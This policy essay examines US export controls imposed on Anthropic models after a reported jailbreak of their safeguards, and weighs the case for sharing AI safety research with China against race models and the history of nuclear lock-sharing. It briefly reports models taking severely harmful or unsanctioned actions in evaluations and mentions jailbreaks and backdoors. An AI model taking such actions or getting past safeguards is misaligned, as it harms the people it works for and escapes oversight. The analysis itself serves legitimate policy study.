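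The two sides also disagree about what the jailbreak could do. Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model, which Anthropic denies. Anthropic has the better public evidence, because it named the models it used for comparison. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* also judged that the abilities in Amazon's report were not cutting-edge. On June 18 four members of Congress, two from each party, asked the Commerce Department for its technical evaluations, according to the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo's *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026). In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law required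 none, S&P Global (2026) reported. The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* connected the order to fears that China could use or copy Mythos itself, which would remain even if Fable's safeguards were excellent.

The government lifted the controls in two steps. On June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic's foreign employees, as well as a list of approved organizations and their foreign staff, to use Mythos 5 again. He kept the right to change that list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 stayed restricted until June 30, so for four days Anthropic's foreign staff could legally use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, but not Fable 5, which was built for the public.

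By the time the controls ended, Anthropic had trained a new filter that stops Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also blocks more harmless coding requests. The company promised government testers expanded early access to major new models and their safeguards, quick notice of significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. The Commerce Department's testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found them extraordinarily strong. The episode led to some additional safety work, although Anthropic had already been cooperating with the government on testing for nearly two years.

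The harm to safety research is real but hard to measure. The order barred foreign employees from the models while Anthropic was repairing a safeguard on one of them. In its two statements, Anthropic didn't say how many safety researchers lost access or name a project that stopped. Outside researchers who wanted to study Fable 5 and people who used it to find and fix software flaws had to wait almost three weeks.

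Foreign evaluators could not legally have tested either model during that time without a license. AISI had helped attack Fable's safeguards before the launch, so the order came too late to prevent that work. In late July, after the controls had ended, AISI ran cybersecurity tests on agents powered by Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It recorded 19 unsanctioned actions across 122 runs, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. A longer ban would have delayed findings like these, but we can only guess whether the June order did.

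A less direct fear is that companies will stop inviting outsiders to look for jailbreaks if one report can get a product pulled from the market the next day. So far, though, Anthropic has opened a program for security researchers to submit jailbreaks of Fable 5. But it did so while trying to regain the government's trust, and a company under less scrutiny might choose differently.

### British testers and the unpublished framework

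An executive order of June 2, 2026 created a voluntary system in which federal agencies can test advanced models up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to The Record. The White House decided to show the framework containing the details only to selected companies, Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed among the open questions which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing those models with foreign governments.

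That second unknown matters most for AISI. It was the only government body outside the United States to get an earlier Mythos model for safety testing, and it released its findings within six days of the model's announcement, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Britain has backed AISI with £360 million, while CAISI was due to receive about $10 million in 2026. CAISI has also become less useful to outside researchers because officials told it in June to pause its public reports on models while the government put the order into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

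In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers. It wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before partners received the models, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). It reversed the request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The reversal followed private lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, according to Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026).

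At least one model was released in the interim without AISI testing it first. AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, but Anthropic left the institute out of its pre-release tests of Mythos 5.1, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Butcher attributes this to the White House. That is plausible, but another possible cause is that Anthropic had paused some outside cybersecurity evaluations after an incident in AISI's own testing, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. There was good reason to test the model, since it took severely harmful actions in about 30 percent of runs in Anthropic's own simulations, down from roughly 80 percent for Mythos 5. Nobody knows whether AISI would have found anything that Anthropic missed.

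The White House had a sensible reason for wanting to go first. A model that finds unknown software flaws is most dangerous before the software's owners have fixed them, and each additional organization with early access is another place access could leak from. This reason concerns only the order of testing, so AISI could still test a model after the Americans and before the public gets it, though time would be limited. If American agencies used three weeks of a 30-day window, the British would have nine days at most.

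A legal exemption for safety research might not have helped AISI in September, because the White House made a request rather than imposing a license requirement. According to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, an official has said that the government doesn't "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily. The article also cites two people familiar with the matter who said companies now need explicit government approval for their lists of early-access partners. After what happened to Fable 5 in June, a company could reasonably see refusing as risky.

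## Does it make everyone safer when a rival knows more about AI safety?

Few Americans would object if British testers learned how to make AI safer. China is a rival, so the case for sharing with it has to rest on self-interest. It goes roughly like this:

1. A catastrophe with advanced AI in one country would harm people in all the others.
2. Rivals will build advanced AI whatever anyone else does.
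3. Developers who know more about safety are less likely to cause a catastrophe.
4. Once somebody has a safety finding, copying it costs almost nothing.

Therefore a country that gives its safety findings to a rival protects its own people almost for free.

The first premise holds only for some accidents. If an AI system in a Chinese hospital recommends the wrong drug, the harm stays in China. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) lists dangers that might cross borders, including the spread of dangerous biotechnology, crises that begin when autonomous military systems fail, and large accidents with AI that runs important parts of the world economy. Papers and code are indeed easy to copy, though the practical skill behind them is harder to copy. The conclusion also depends on an unstated premise, that the findings give the rival nothing except safety.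 Even where that is true, it is uncertain whether rivals would build advanced AI regardless and whether safety knowledge would make them cause fewer disasters.

### Safety knowledge as a public good

Economists call something a public good when one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else and it is hard to stop anyone from using it. A published safety method fits this definition well, since a lab in Shanghai can use it without taking anything from a lab in San Francisco. Economists usually predict that the world will have too little of such a good, because whoever pays for it gets only part of the benefit. For example, if a method cost $10 million to develop and spared each of three countries $6 million in expected harm, it would be worth $18 million to the three together, but none of them would pay for it alone.

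Gan (2026) applies similar reasoning to haste in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Each lab bears only part of the danger its speed creates, which gives it a reason to hurry. In an illustrative scenario, three competing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule, they would take 69 months. The labs also hurry because each wants commercial leadership, and Gan tries to separate the two causes. On average, the shared danger accounts for 35 percent of the extra catastrophe risk in the more dangerous version of the scenario and 56 percent in the milder one. Gan holds the labs' safety effort fixed, so these figures don't measure how much safety research is missing.

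Safety knowledge is less public in practice than the theory requires, because companies can keep it secret and export rules can keep it from foreigners. Some of it also pays for itself, since customers want products that do what they ask. The shortage is probably worst for work that benefits everyone but doesn't help sell products, such as testing whether a model would deceive its overseers.

An exemption would spread existing findings but wouldn't fund new ones. It could even reduce the total amount of safety research if a rival's developers, given free access to American findings, did less safety work themselves. *Notes on risk compensation*, an online essay, calls this crowding out. Subsidies address the shortage of research more directly, but Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, found that subsidies for safety-conscious developers don't reliably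 improve safety when those developers are only slightly more careful than their competitors.

### Who wants to share, and who doesn't

*A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in the Cairo Review, argues broadly for working with China. It blames US policy for blocking an international safety regime and argues that no guardrails will be acceptable worldwide unless China's government and companies take part. Bucknall and colleagues suggest more selective cooperation, in which a state could share methods that reliably reduce the risk of an AI system copying and improving itself without human approval, if sharing them lowers global risk and reveals no sensitive commercial or security information.

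RAND wants American and Chinese experts to talk but considers it safer to avoid technical matters. It prefers topics such as risk-management procedures and incident reporting. Americans might learn something about incident reporting, since all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of it.

Some members of Congress want to cut research ties altogether. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act, which would stop American companies from doing AI research in China or with Chinese companies. Later that year Representative John Moolenaar, chairman of the House select committee on China, proposed the SAFE Research Act, which would deny federal research money to scientists who work with institutions tied to China and other adversaries. Both proposals would restrict joint projects based on who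 the partner is, even if the research is about safety.

### Would rivals build it anyway?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said "I think so" when asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce such a deal. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses this exchange to introduce a model of two competing firms. When the risk of disaster is low relative to the profits, each firm keeps developing regardless of what the other does. When the risk is high, each would rather stop, but only if the other stops too. Fudenberg and Koh think the model may also apply to countries.

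Other models differ on how strongly the danger of catastrophe discourages racing. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), governments choose between pausing and racing with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, and self-interest can lead them to a moratorium. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the players race however large the catastrophe would be. These results follow from assumptions about what governments want, which nobody has measured.

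The case for sharing safety research is stronger under the more pessimistic model, in which no danger will slow a rival down. Safety knowledge can't make such a rival more reckless, and the systems it builds will be safer. But if fear of an accident is holding the rival back, safety knowledge may remove some of that fear.

The answer also depends on what the knowledge does. In the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms develop AI while a safety threshold rises at a steady speed. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both face a risk of disaster. The firms can race, or they can pace themselves to stay at the threshold. Knowledge that lowers the risk above the threshold favors racing, but knowledge that makes the threshold rise faster favors pacing, because a firm that waits for safety then gives up less growth.

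An example shows how strong this second effect can be. Suppose the risk above the threshold is constant, with a disaster rate of 0.3 in the model's units, and a firm's own progress raises its profits twice as fast as its rival's progress lowers them. If the threshold rises at half the firms' top speed, the formulas in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* rule out lasting restraint for any rate below 0.5, so the firms race. If it rises at 90 percent of top speed, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium for any rate above 0.2, but pacing still is. So a finding that lets people handle more capable AI safely gives rivals a reason to wait for the next such finding, while one that only makes recklessness less deadly gives them a reason to race.

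### A race in which precautions cost speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c*, distributed uniformly between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

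A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, each team weighs a slightly better chance of winning against a slightly higher chance of disaster. The teams settle on a safety level of *s* = μ/(*en*), or on full safety if that exceeds 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*. With two teams, μ = 0.5 and enmity *e* = 1, it is 75 percent. Halving the enmity lowers it to 50 percent. Armstrong and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce enmity, including sharing technologies or discoveries.

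Their model has no separate quantity for safety knowledge, but one is easy to add. Suppose new knowledge halves the speed a team loses by taking full precautions. The score becomes *c* − *s*/2, which has the same effect as doubling μ. In the example with *e* = 1, the chance of disaster falls from 75 to 50 percent. The third premise holds here because skipping precautions no longer gives a team much of a lead.

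But joint research can also show each side how far the other has got. In the same example, the chance of disaster is 83 percent if all teams know each other's capabilities, compared with 75 percent if no team knows any team's capabilities. This doesn't hold in every case. In Emery-Xu, Park and Trager's *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, states compete less when they discover they are far apart and harder when they discover they are close. A safety paper can avoid much of this problem by leaving out how well its authors' newest model performs.

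### When safer AI leads to more accidents

When safety becomes easier to achieve, real developers can respond by building more dangerous systems, an option that *Racing to the Precipice* leaves out of its model. Economists call this risk compensation: when an activity becomes safer, people do more of it or do it less carefully. RAND worries that sharing safety techniques, which it likens to "seatbelts and brakes," would help Chinese organizations develop AI faster.

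In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) study when states deploy a risky technology before learning how to make it safe. In their model, two states gradually learn about the technology, which is completely safe at the highest level of knowledge. Until then, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build or, if it knows enough, deploy a weaker version it understands better. The most powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning the race, but it also carries a higher risk of disaster, and a disaster would hurt both states. Stafford and colleagues assume each state would rather lose the race than suffer the disaster.

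In one example, one state is ahead and enmity is fairly low. The states' behavior depends on how likely the most powerful version of the technology is to cause a disaster each time somebody deploys it.

- Above about 20 percent, both states wait as long as one of them is ahead, and if the laggard catches up they deploy only the weaker version.
- Between about 17 and 20 percent, the laggard waits while the leader deploys the weaker version. If the laggard catches up, both deploy the most powerful version.
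- Below about 17 percent, both always deploy the most powerful version they can build.

A safety advance that cuts the risk of each deployment from 21 to 16 percent therefore also changes what both states do. Under the example's other assumptions, the chance that the race ends in disaster rises from about 4 to about 17 percent. The rise is so sharp partly because the states in the example have only a few options, and real governments might adjust more gradually.

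Stafford and colleagues conclude that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety results until they can reduce the risk substantially. They are writing about weapons and other uses of AI to gain power over rivals, so the advice doesn't automatically apply to a chatbot. Safety knowledge is more likely to help when rivals are bitter enemies, because they are already willing to deploy their most powerful technology.

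Trager, Bova, Emery-Xu, Stafford and Dafoe built a related model in which each developer chooses a combination of safety and performance. A safety breakthrough lets developers have more safety at the same performance, but competition may push them to use some or all of the gain to raise performance instead. According to Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, safety advances always reduce risk when developers are already at a "performance boundary", where raising performance further would cost too much. Total risk can rise in this model only if the advance works at every level of performance and a particular formula decides who wins. Modeling Cooperation thinks this is highly unlikely in practice and is more concerned that competition will cancel the benefit.

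In a simpler example with invented numbers, a rival runs 10 AI systems, each with a 2 percent chance of a serious accident in a year, so it can expect 0.20 accidents a year. Shared safety knowledge halves the chance for each system to 1 percent. Total risk then rises only if the rival decides to run more than 20 systems.

| Systems | Chance of an accident in each | Expected accidents | Chance of at least one |
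|---|---|---|---|
| 10, before sharing | 2% | 0.20 | 18% |
| 10 | 1% | 0.10 | 10% |
| 15 | 1% | 0.15 | 14% |
| 20 | 1% | 0.20 | 18% |
| 30 | 1% | 0.30 | 26% |

The last column assumes that accidents happen independently. The expected number of accidents is the number of systems, *N*, times the chance of an accident in each, *p*. It rises if *N* grows by a larger factor than *p* falls (*N*₁/*N*₀ > *p*₀/*p*₁). In the example *p* halves, so expected accidents would rise only if the rival more than doubled its number of systems.

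Small improvements are much easier to cancel out than large ones. If knowledge cuts the risk per system by 10 percent, the rival needs only 11 percent more systems to return the total risk to its original level. It would need ten times as many after a 90 percent cut. The rival may also change how it uses its systems. If it moves its 10 systems from customer service to air defense, each accident could be far worse, and the expected harm could rise even though accidents become rarer.

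Nobody has measured how strongly AI developers react in this way. *Notes on risk compensation* cites a 1975 study by the economist Sam Peltzman, in which American drivers largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. The essay also argues that if planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, almost nobody would fly, so there would be fewer crashes than there are now. But once flying was common, further safety work greatly reduced crashes per flight, and there was little to gain from flying recklessly.

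AI could resemble either stage of aviation. A government that keeps AI out of its missile forces because it doesn't trust the technology might start using it there after a modest improvement in safety. A company that already sells its best model to everyone who will pay has less room to expand the model's use. The supply of chips also limits expansion. If a Chinese developer already uses every chip it can get, a better safeguard won't let it run three times as many systems, though it may put the same systems to riskier uses.

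### A lead of a few months

RAND accepts that Chinese researchers will probably discover most of the same technical secrets eventually, and that hoarding insights may only delay this. But it argues that even a few months' lead could be an important advantage, especially if progress at the leading labs becomes much faster.

If a rival would soon rediscover a safety finding, the arguments for sharing it and for withholding it are both weaker. Suppose Chinese researchers would find a method themselves in six months. By sharing it now, the United States gives up at most six months of any advantage the method offers, but it also adds only six months of safety. If the rival in the example above keeps to 10 systems, getting the method six months early prevents 0.05 accidents.

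A few months would matter more if AI progress were very fast. In Gan's scenario, three quarters of the danger falls in the last 3 of the 18 months, so a safety method that reached a rival six months late could miss the dangerous period entirely. Fast progress would also make a technical lead more valuable. RAND's point is therefore a good reason to withhold findings that also make AI more capable, but not those that only prevent accidents.

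Supporters of a lead often say that it would give the leading country time to make its own AI safe. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that racing reduces the time available for safety work. If progress is twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each generation of AI for safety research before the next one replaces it. A lead provides time for safety work only if the leader is willing to slow down and use it.

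Falling behind can also make a rival more reckless. In the experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people chose between safe and unsafe development, and those who were behind chose unsafe development more often. Stafford and colleagues find something similar for bitter rivals, as long as the laggard has a realistic chance of winning. A laggard with no such chance tends to hold back, so a very large lead can be safer than a small one.

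A government might also withhold safety findings to get something in return. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a deal in which a technology leader shares some discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue a particularly dangerous technology. The deal is based on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that give up nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear power. The paper's model does not include safety investment. An open exemption would give safety findings away without getting anything in return. But withholding them gives a leader little bargaining power, because a leader that fears accidents abroad wants the rival to have them anyway. Commercially valuable technology would work better.

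### Obedient AI in hostile hands

An aligned AI system can serve harmful intentions as well as good ones. RAND notes that reinforcement learning from human feedback can train a model to follow Communist Party ideology as well as it can train one to respect freedom and equality. RAND also expects China to use AI in more military and other strategic systems if the AI is easier to control. This wider use could make China a more formidable competitor, or cause a crisis if the AI is somewhat safer but still unreliable.

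Unreliable AI in a hostile country may protect outsiders or endanger them, depending on how it fails. A censorship system that misses half the banned posts frustrates the government and harms nobody abroad, but a military system that mistakes a flock of birds for an attack could harm millions of people.

Suppose that a hostile government's AI project has a 50 percent chance of succeeding, a 40 percent chance of failing harmlessly and a 10 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. If catastrophe counts as a loss of 1 for outsiders and success as a loss of 0.2, their expected loss is 0.20. A method that makes the AI more reliable in general might raise the chance of success to 85 percent and cut the chance of catastrophe to 5 percent. The expected loss would rise slightly, to 0.22, because most of the harmless failures would become successes. A method that turns half of the catastrophes into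 successes and changes nothing else would lower the expected loss from 0.20 to 0.16.

These numbers are invented, but they show that the objection is strongest for general techniques for making models follow instructions. It is much weaker for a filter that stops terrorists from getting help with a pathogen, because such a filter gives a government little new power over anyone. These filters are useful in China too. According to the Cairo Review, some advanced models that Chinese companies had released by early 2025 lacked guardrails against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

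Some people may consider a rival's success worse than a catastrophe, and for them, making the rival's AI safer would be a mistake. Armstrong and colleagues leave this possibility out of their model. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who warn that reasoning similar to the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red" could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative is to fall behind.

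## What does the sharing of nuclear safety technology show?

Models of AI races rest on guesses about how rivals behave, but the history of nuclear weapons includes real cases. The United States has had to decide several times whether to help another nuclear power prevent unauthorized detonation of its weapons. It told the Soviet Union about its coded locks in the 1960s and later refused to share them with China and Pakistan.

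### Coded locks and the Soviet Union

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock that prevents the unauthorized detonation of a nuclear weapon. *U.S. Secretly Aids Pakistan in Guarding Nuclear Arms* (Sanger and Broad, 2007), a New York Times report, describes how it works. A switch sits in the weapon's firing circuit, and the correct code starts a timer for arming and detonation. Most switches disable themselves after a fixed number of wrong codes, and some set off a small explosion that ruins the warhead. The delicate part of the design is burying the switch deep enough in the weapon that a thief can't bypass it.

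The United States first wanted PALs to guard against misuse by its own allies and soldiers. It had stationed nuclear weapons with NATO forces in Europe, and officials feared that an ally might seize one or that somebody might make "a psychotic attempt to fire one", according to the National Security Archive. President Kennedy stopped sending more weapons until there were plans to fit them with locks. His order of June 6, 1962, *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO*, committed the government to buying locks for every nuclear weapon in NATO commands, whether the troops were American or not.

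These locks could not stop a Soviet officer from firing without orders. According to RAND, the United States therefore shared the technology with the Soviet Union to make an accidental or rogue launch less likely. How much it shared is less clear, because officials told Sanger and Broad that the United States had in the past shared ideas about such safeguards, but not the technologies themselves. Both accounts could be right if Washington passed on the basic design and kept the details that make a lock hard to bypass. Soviet engineers would still have learned roughly how to solve the problem, and the design would not have helped them build a more powerful bomb.

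The political scientist Jeffrey Ding compares such cases in *Keep Your Enemies Safer*. He argues that a transfer's success depends on how complex the technology is, how much sensitive design information it reveals, and whether experts on the two sides already know one another. These conditions are related. An engineer can explain a simple lock in a few pages, but explaining a lock built into a warhead takes long conversations about the warhead, which few governments would allow between strangers.

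RAND also credits earlier contact with making the US-Soviet cooperation work. But scientists from the two countries' weapons laboratories had no chance to meet and work together until 1988, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, so any contact that helped in the 1960s must have been between other people. Early PALs were perhaps simple enough that the weapons designers didn't need to meet.

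### China asks for help

In the early 1980s Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, toured China's nuclear test site as a private citizen. Chinese specialists there asked for help with permissive action links (PALs), which prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, and Agnew took their request to Washington. Hecker (2026), who ran Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, writes in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that the Department of Energy refused, saying the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty didn't allow such help.

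In the early 1990s the Clinton administration also decided against sharing PALs with China. Sanger and Broad report that its experts feared the technology would improve Chinese warheads and show China how American systems worked. But in 1994 Hecker and colleagues at Los Alamos concluded that China had built its weapons mainly to be reliable and depended on careful handling to keep them safe. The warheads apparently lacked "one-point safety", the property that accidentally setting off the conventional explosive at a single point doesn't cause a significant nuclear explosion. The Los Alamos group also thought that Russia might already have helped China with PALs. If so, the American refusals delayed Chinese PALs by about a dozen years, and Russia rather than the United States gained whatever knowledge came from helping.

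RAND partly blames a lack of earlier contact for the failure to cooperate with China. Hecker's history casts doubt on this as the main reason, since Chinese physicists had visited Los Alamos since 1978, the father of China's hydrogen bomb came in 1988, and Americans from Los Alamos toured the Chinese test site in 1990. Much of this contact concerned basic physics, so the two sides may not have known each other well enough to discuss warheads. But the officials who refused cited the law and the danger of helping a rival's weapons program.

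American and Chinese laboratories started a joint program in the mid-1990s. Hecker wanted it to include the safety of nuclear weapons, but the State Department limited it to nonproliferation and to methods of guarding and tracking nuclear material. In June 1998 the laboratories spent a week in Beijing demonstrating these methods to Chinese officials.

The program ended in 1999, when a congressional committee under Representative Christopher Cox accused China of stealing the designs of advanced American warheads. An expert panel under Admiral David Jeremiah agreed that China had obtained classified warhead information by espionage and had probably benefited from it. However, the panel thought scientific contacts could still be valuable for safety and advised against ending them. A few years later, China offered to resume the program if the United States confirmed in writing that the earlier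 cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. The Bush administration would not confirm in writing that it had been mutually beneficial.

Work with China's civilian institutes recovered for a while, and the two countries improved security at 11 facilities with radioactive material before the 2008 Beijing Olympics. Official engagement on nuclear security has since broken down too, according to NTI (2026), a nonprofit that helped hold unofficial talks near Beijing in July 2026.

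Hecker helped create the laboratory program and has reason to defend it, but his account also includes evidence against it. He believes that Chinese visitors cared less about particular secrets than about how American laboratories did research, and that China later rebuilt its own weapons complex on the American model. For AI, this is a reason to worry more about joint projects than about papers.

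### Pakistan and the fear of higher readiness

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Bush administration considered giving PALs to Pakistan. Many of the government's nuclear experts were in favor because they thought terrorists might get hold of Pakistan's weapons. But government lawyers concluded that even protective equipment for the weapons program would violate the Nonproliferation Treaty and American law, and some officials feared teaching Pakistan too much about American weapons. The Pakistanis, for their part, suspected that an American lock could contain a secret "kill switch" for turning off their weapons.

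Instead, the United States spent almost $100 million on training and on equipment such as helicopters, night-vision goggles and nuclear detectors. *Managing the Danger from Pakistan's Nuclear Stockpile* (Lewis, 2010) reports that Sandia National Laboratories trained about 200 Pakistanis. Pakistan did not tell the Americans where all the equipment went, because doing so could have revealed where it kept its weapons.

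According to RAND, American policymakers also worried that Pakistan would keep its weapons at higher readiness if it had better control over them, and that this would raise the total risk. The worry makes sense because in 2010 Pakistan kept most of its weapons in pieces, with the nuclear cores separate from the rest, so a thief who broke into a store wouldn't find a working bomb. If leaders trusted a lock enough to store the weapons assembled, they might lose a safeguard that was better than the lock.

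No one knows what Pakistan would have done with American PALs, but it installed coded devices of its own. It was still storing its weapons in pieces in 2010, so those devices evidently hadn't led it to keep the weapons assembled. This is only weak evidence against the fear that PALs would have that effect. Lewis thinks the Pakistani devices sit outside the warhead and are easier to bypass than real PALs, so Pakistan's leaders may have relied on them less.

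Lewis was more worried about the way the help reached Pakistan. If Pakistani officials believed that talks with Americans had revealed where their weapons were, they might put the weapons on alert early in a crisis, fearing that the United States would seize them or India would strike first. Publishing a description of a lock would not create this danger, which comes from close contact. In *No PALs For Paks* (2007), Lewis recalls a 1999 article in which a friend called for declassifying basic information about PALs after Pakistan's military coup. Declassification would also have addressed the concern about a kill switch, since Pakistan could have built its own locks.

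Agnew wanted to go further and share the technology with any country that had nuclear weapons. "Anybody who joins the club should be helped to get this," he told Sanger and Broad.

The law was a less absolute barrier than the Chinese and Pakistani cases suggest. In the early 1970s the Nixon administration wanted to help France with its warheads, including their safety, and worked around the legal limits with "negative guidance", in which French scientists described their plans and the Americans let them know whether they were on the right track. After the Cold War, the United States and Russia each declassified warhead information so that they could exchange safety and security techniques faster. American leaders found ways to help when they wanted to, so the legal objection probably mattered most when officials were already reluctant. A written exemption for safety technology would have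 removed that objection in the Chinese and Pakistani cases, but officials would still have feared improving the other country's weapons.

### Measuring each other's explosions

Near the end of the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union did joint technical work without exchanging weapon designs. They had agreed in 1974 on the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited the size of nuclear tests, but a dispute over how to verify it had held up ratification. They decided to settle the dispute with an experiment. Each country would set off a nuclear explosion at its own test site, and both would measure each explosion's yield, the energy it released.

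The first explosion was in Nevada on August 17, 1988, and the second was in September near Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan. Scientists and observers from each country attended the other's test and discussed the results, according to a statement published by the Reagan Library (1988). Both teams brought their own instruments so they could compare their methods on the same explosion. The Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat* reported that the Soviets let the Americans drill a hole at Semipalatinsk with their own rig. The comparison led the two countries to agree on a verification procedure, and the treaty was in force by 1990, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab*.

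This worked because the two governments had chosen a narrow question. Measuring the size of an explosion requires instruments close to it, but not drawings of the bomb. The hosts also held the Nevada test only to demonstrate the instruments, so they didn't have to invite Soviet scientists to the trial of a new weapon. Some risk remained, since both delegations included intelligence agents, according to the Nevada Test Site Oral History Project's *Interview with Troy Wade* (2004). The closest equivalent in AI is research on verifying a developer's claims about a model.

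Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet team in Nevada, thought that meeting American nuclear physicists mattered more than the measurements. The relationships helped when the Soviet Union collapsed and the two countries' laboratories began working together to secure Russia's weapons and nuclear material. This is the best support for the view that early contact makes later cooperation easier, though the laboratories also cooperated because the Americans feared that weapons would be stolen and the Russian laboratories lacked money.

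### How AI differs

A permissive action link (PAL) controls whether a nuclear weapon can fire and adds nothing to its explosive power. Many alignment methods, by contrast, are part of how a developer trains a model, and some also make the model more useful, so a government can't always share safety methods while withholding the rest of the technology. The difference is partly one of degree. Advanced PALs are built so deeply into a warhead that explaining one can reveal how the warhead works, while some AI safeguards are separate parts. A filter that screens a finished model's answers, for instance, is more like an early PAL than like a training method.

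It is also much easier to tell whether a PAL works than whether an alignment method does. Engineers can enter a wrong code and see whether the switch stays open. An AI system that behaves well in every test may still behave badly in a situation that nobody tested, so an alignment method gives a rival less certain protection than a PAL does.

Another difference is that nuclear weapon designs are secret unless a government releases them, whereas AI researchers already publish many of their safety methods. The nuclear cases are therefore more relevant to joint projects and to findings that AI companies keep to themselves.

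Finally, governments owned both the locks and the weapons, so the White House could decide to share PALs and the Soviet government could order their use. An exemption for AI safety research would only permit an American company to share its findings, and each Chinese developer would then decide whether to use them. Soviet leaders also had a selfish reason to want a lock, because it stopped their own officers from firing without orders. A company has less reason to adopt safety measures that mainly protect other people.

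### What carries over to AI

Sharing a general idea is still safer than sharing a full design. An American developer could warn a Chinese one about a newly discovered failure and describe the kind of fix that worked, without sending any code. But withholding the details protects less in AI than it did with warheads. A country that hears about a coded lock still has to engineer one, whereas a good programmer may be able to turn a short description of a training method into working software within days. If the idea also improves performance, leaving out the code won't keep the improvement from a rival for long.

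The kill switch closely resembles the hidden backdoors that Bucknall and colleagues warn about in joint AI projects. A Chinese developer would have good reason to distrust a finished American monitoring program, just as Pakistan distrusted American locks. The developer could more easily trust a published method, because it could check the reasoning and write its own version.

RAND recommends talks with Chinese AI experts partly because the PAL cases suggest that later cooperation may depend on earlier contact. The Russian case supports this advice, but the Chinese one shows how easily politics can end such contacts. The 1990s laboratory program with China had State Department approval, kept to narrow topics and was overseen by a group from six government bodies, yet it still ended after the Cox Report. An exemption that makes AI safety cooperation legal may therefore not protect it from another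 spy scandal.

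## How much does safety research improve AI capabilities?

Some AI safety research, unlike coded locks on nuclear weapons, also makes the technology itself more useful or cheaper to build. A government can exempt safety research without helping a rival much if this spillover is small, but if it is large, an exemption could undo part of what export controls on chips achieve.

Safety research can improve capabilities in several ways. A safety method may make the product better. A discovery about how models work may give someone an idea for a better design. And a developer may train a model in a dangerous ability by using the test meant to detect it.

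### A small model that people preferred to a large one

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI's alignment team used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train the language model GPT-3 to follow instructions. GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word on web pages, so it often ignored requests or made up facts. Contractors wrote good answers for GPT-3 to imitate, then ranked different answers to the same prompts. The team used the rankings to train a second model to predict people's preferences, and adjusted GPT-3 until its answers scored well with that model.

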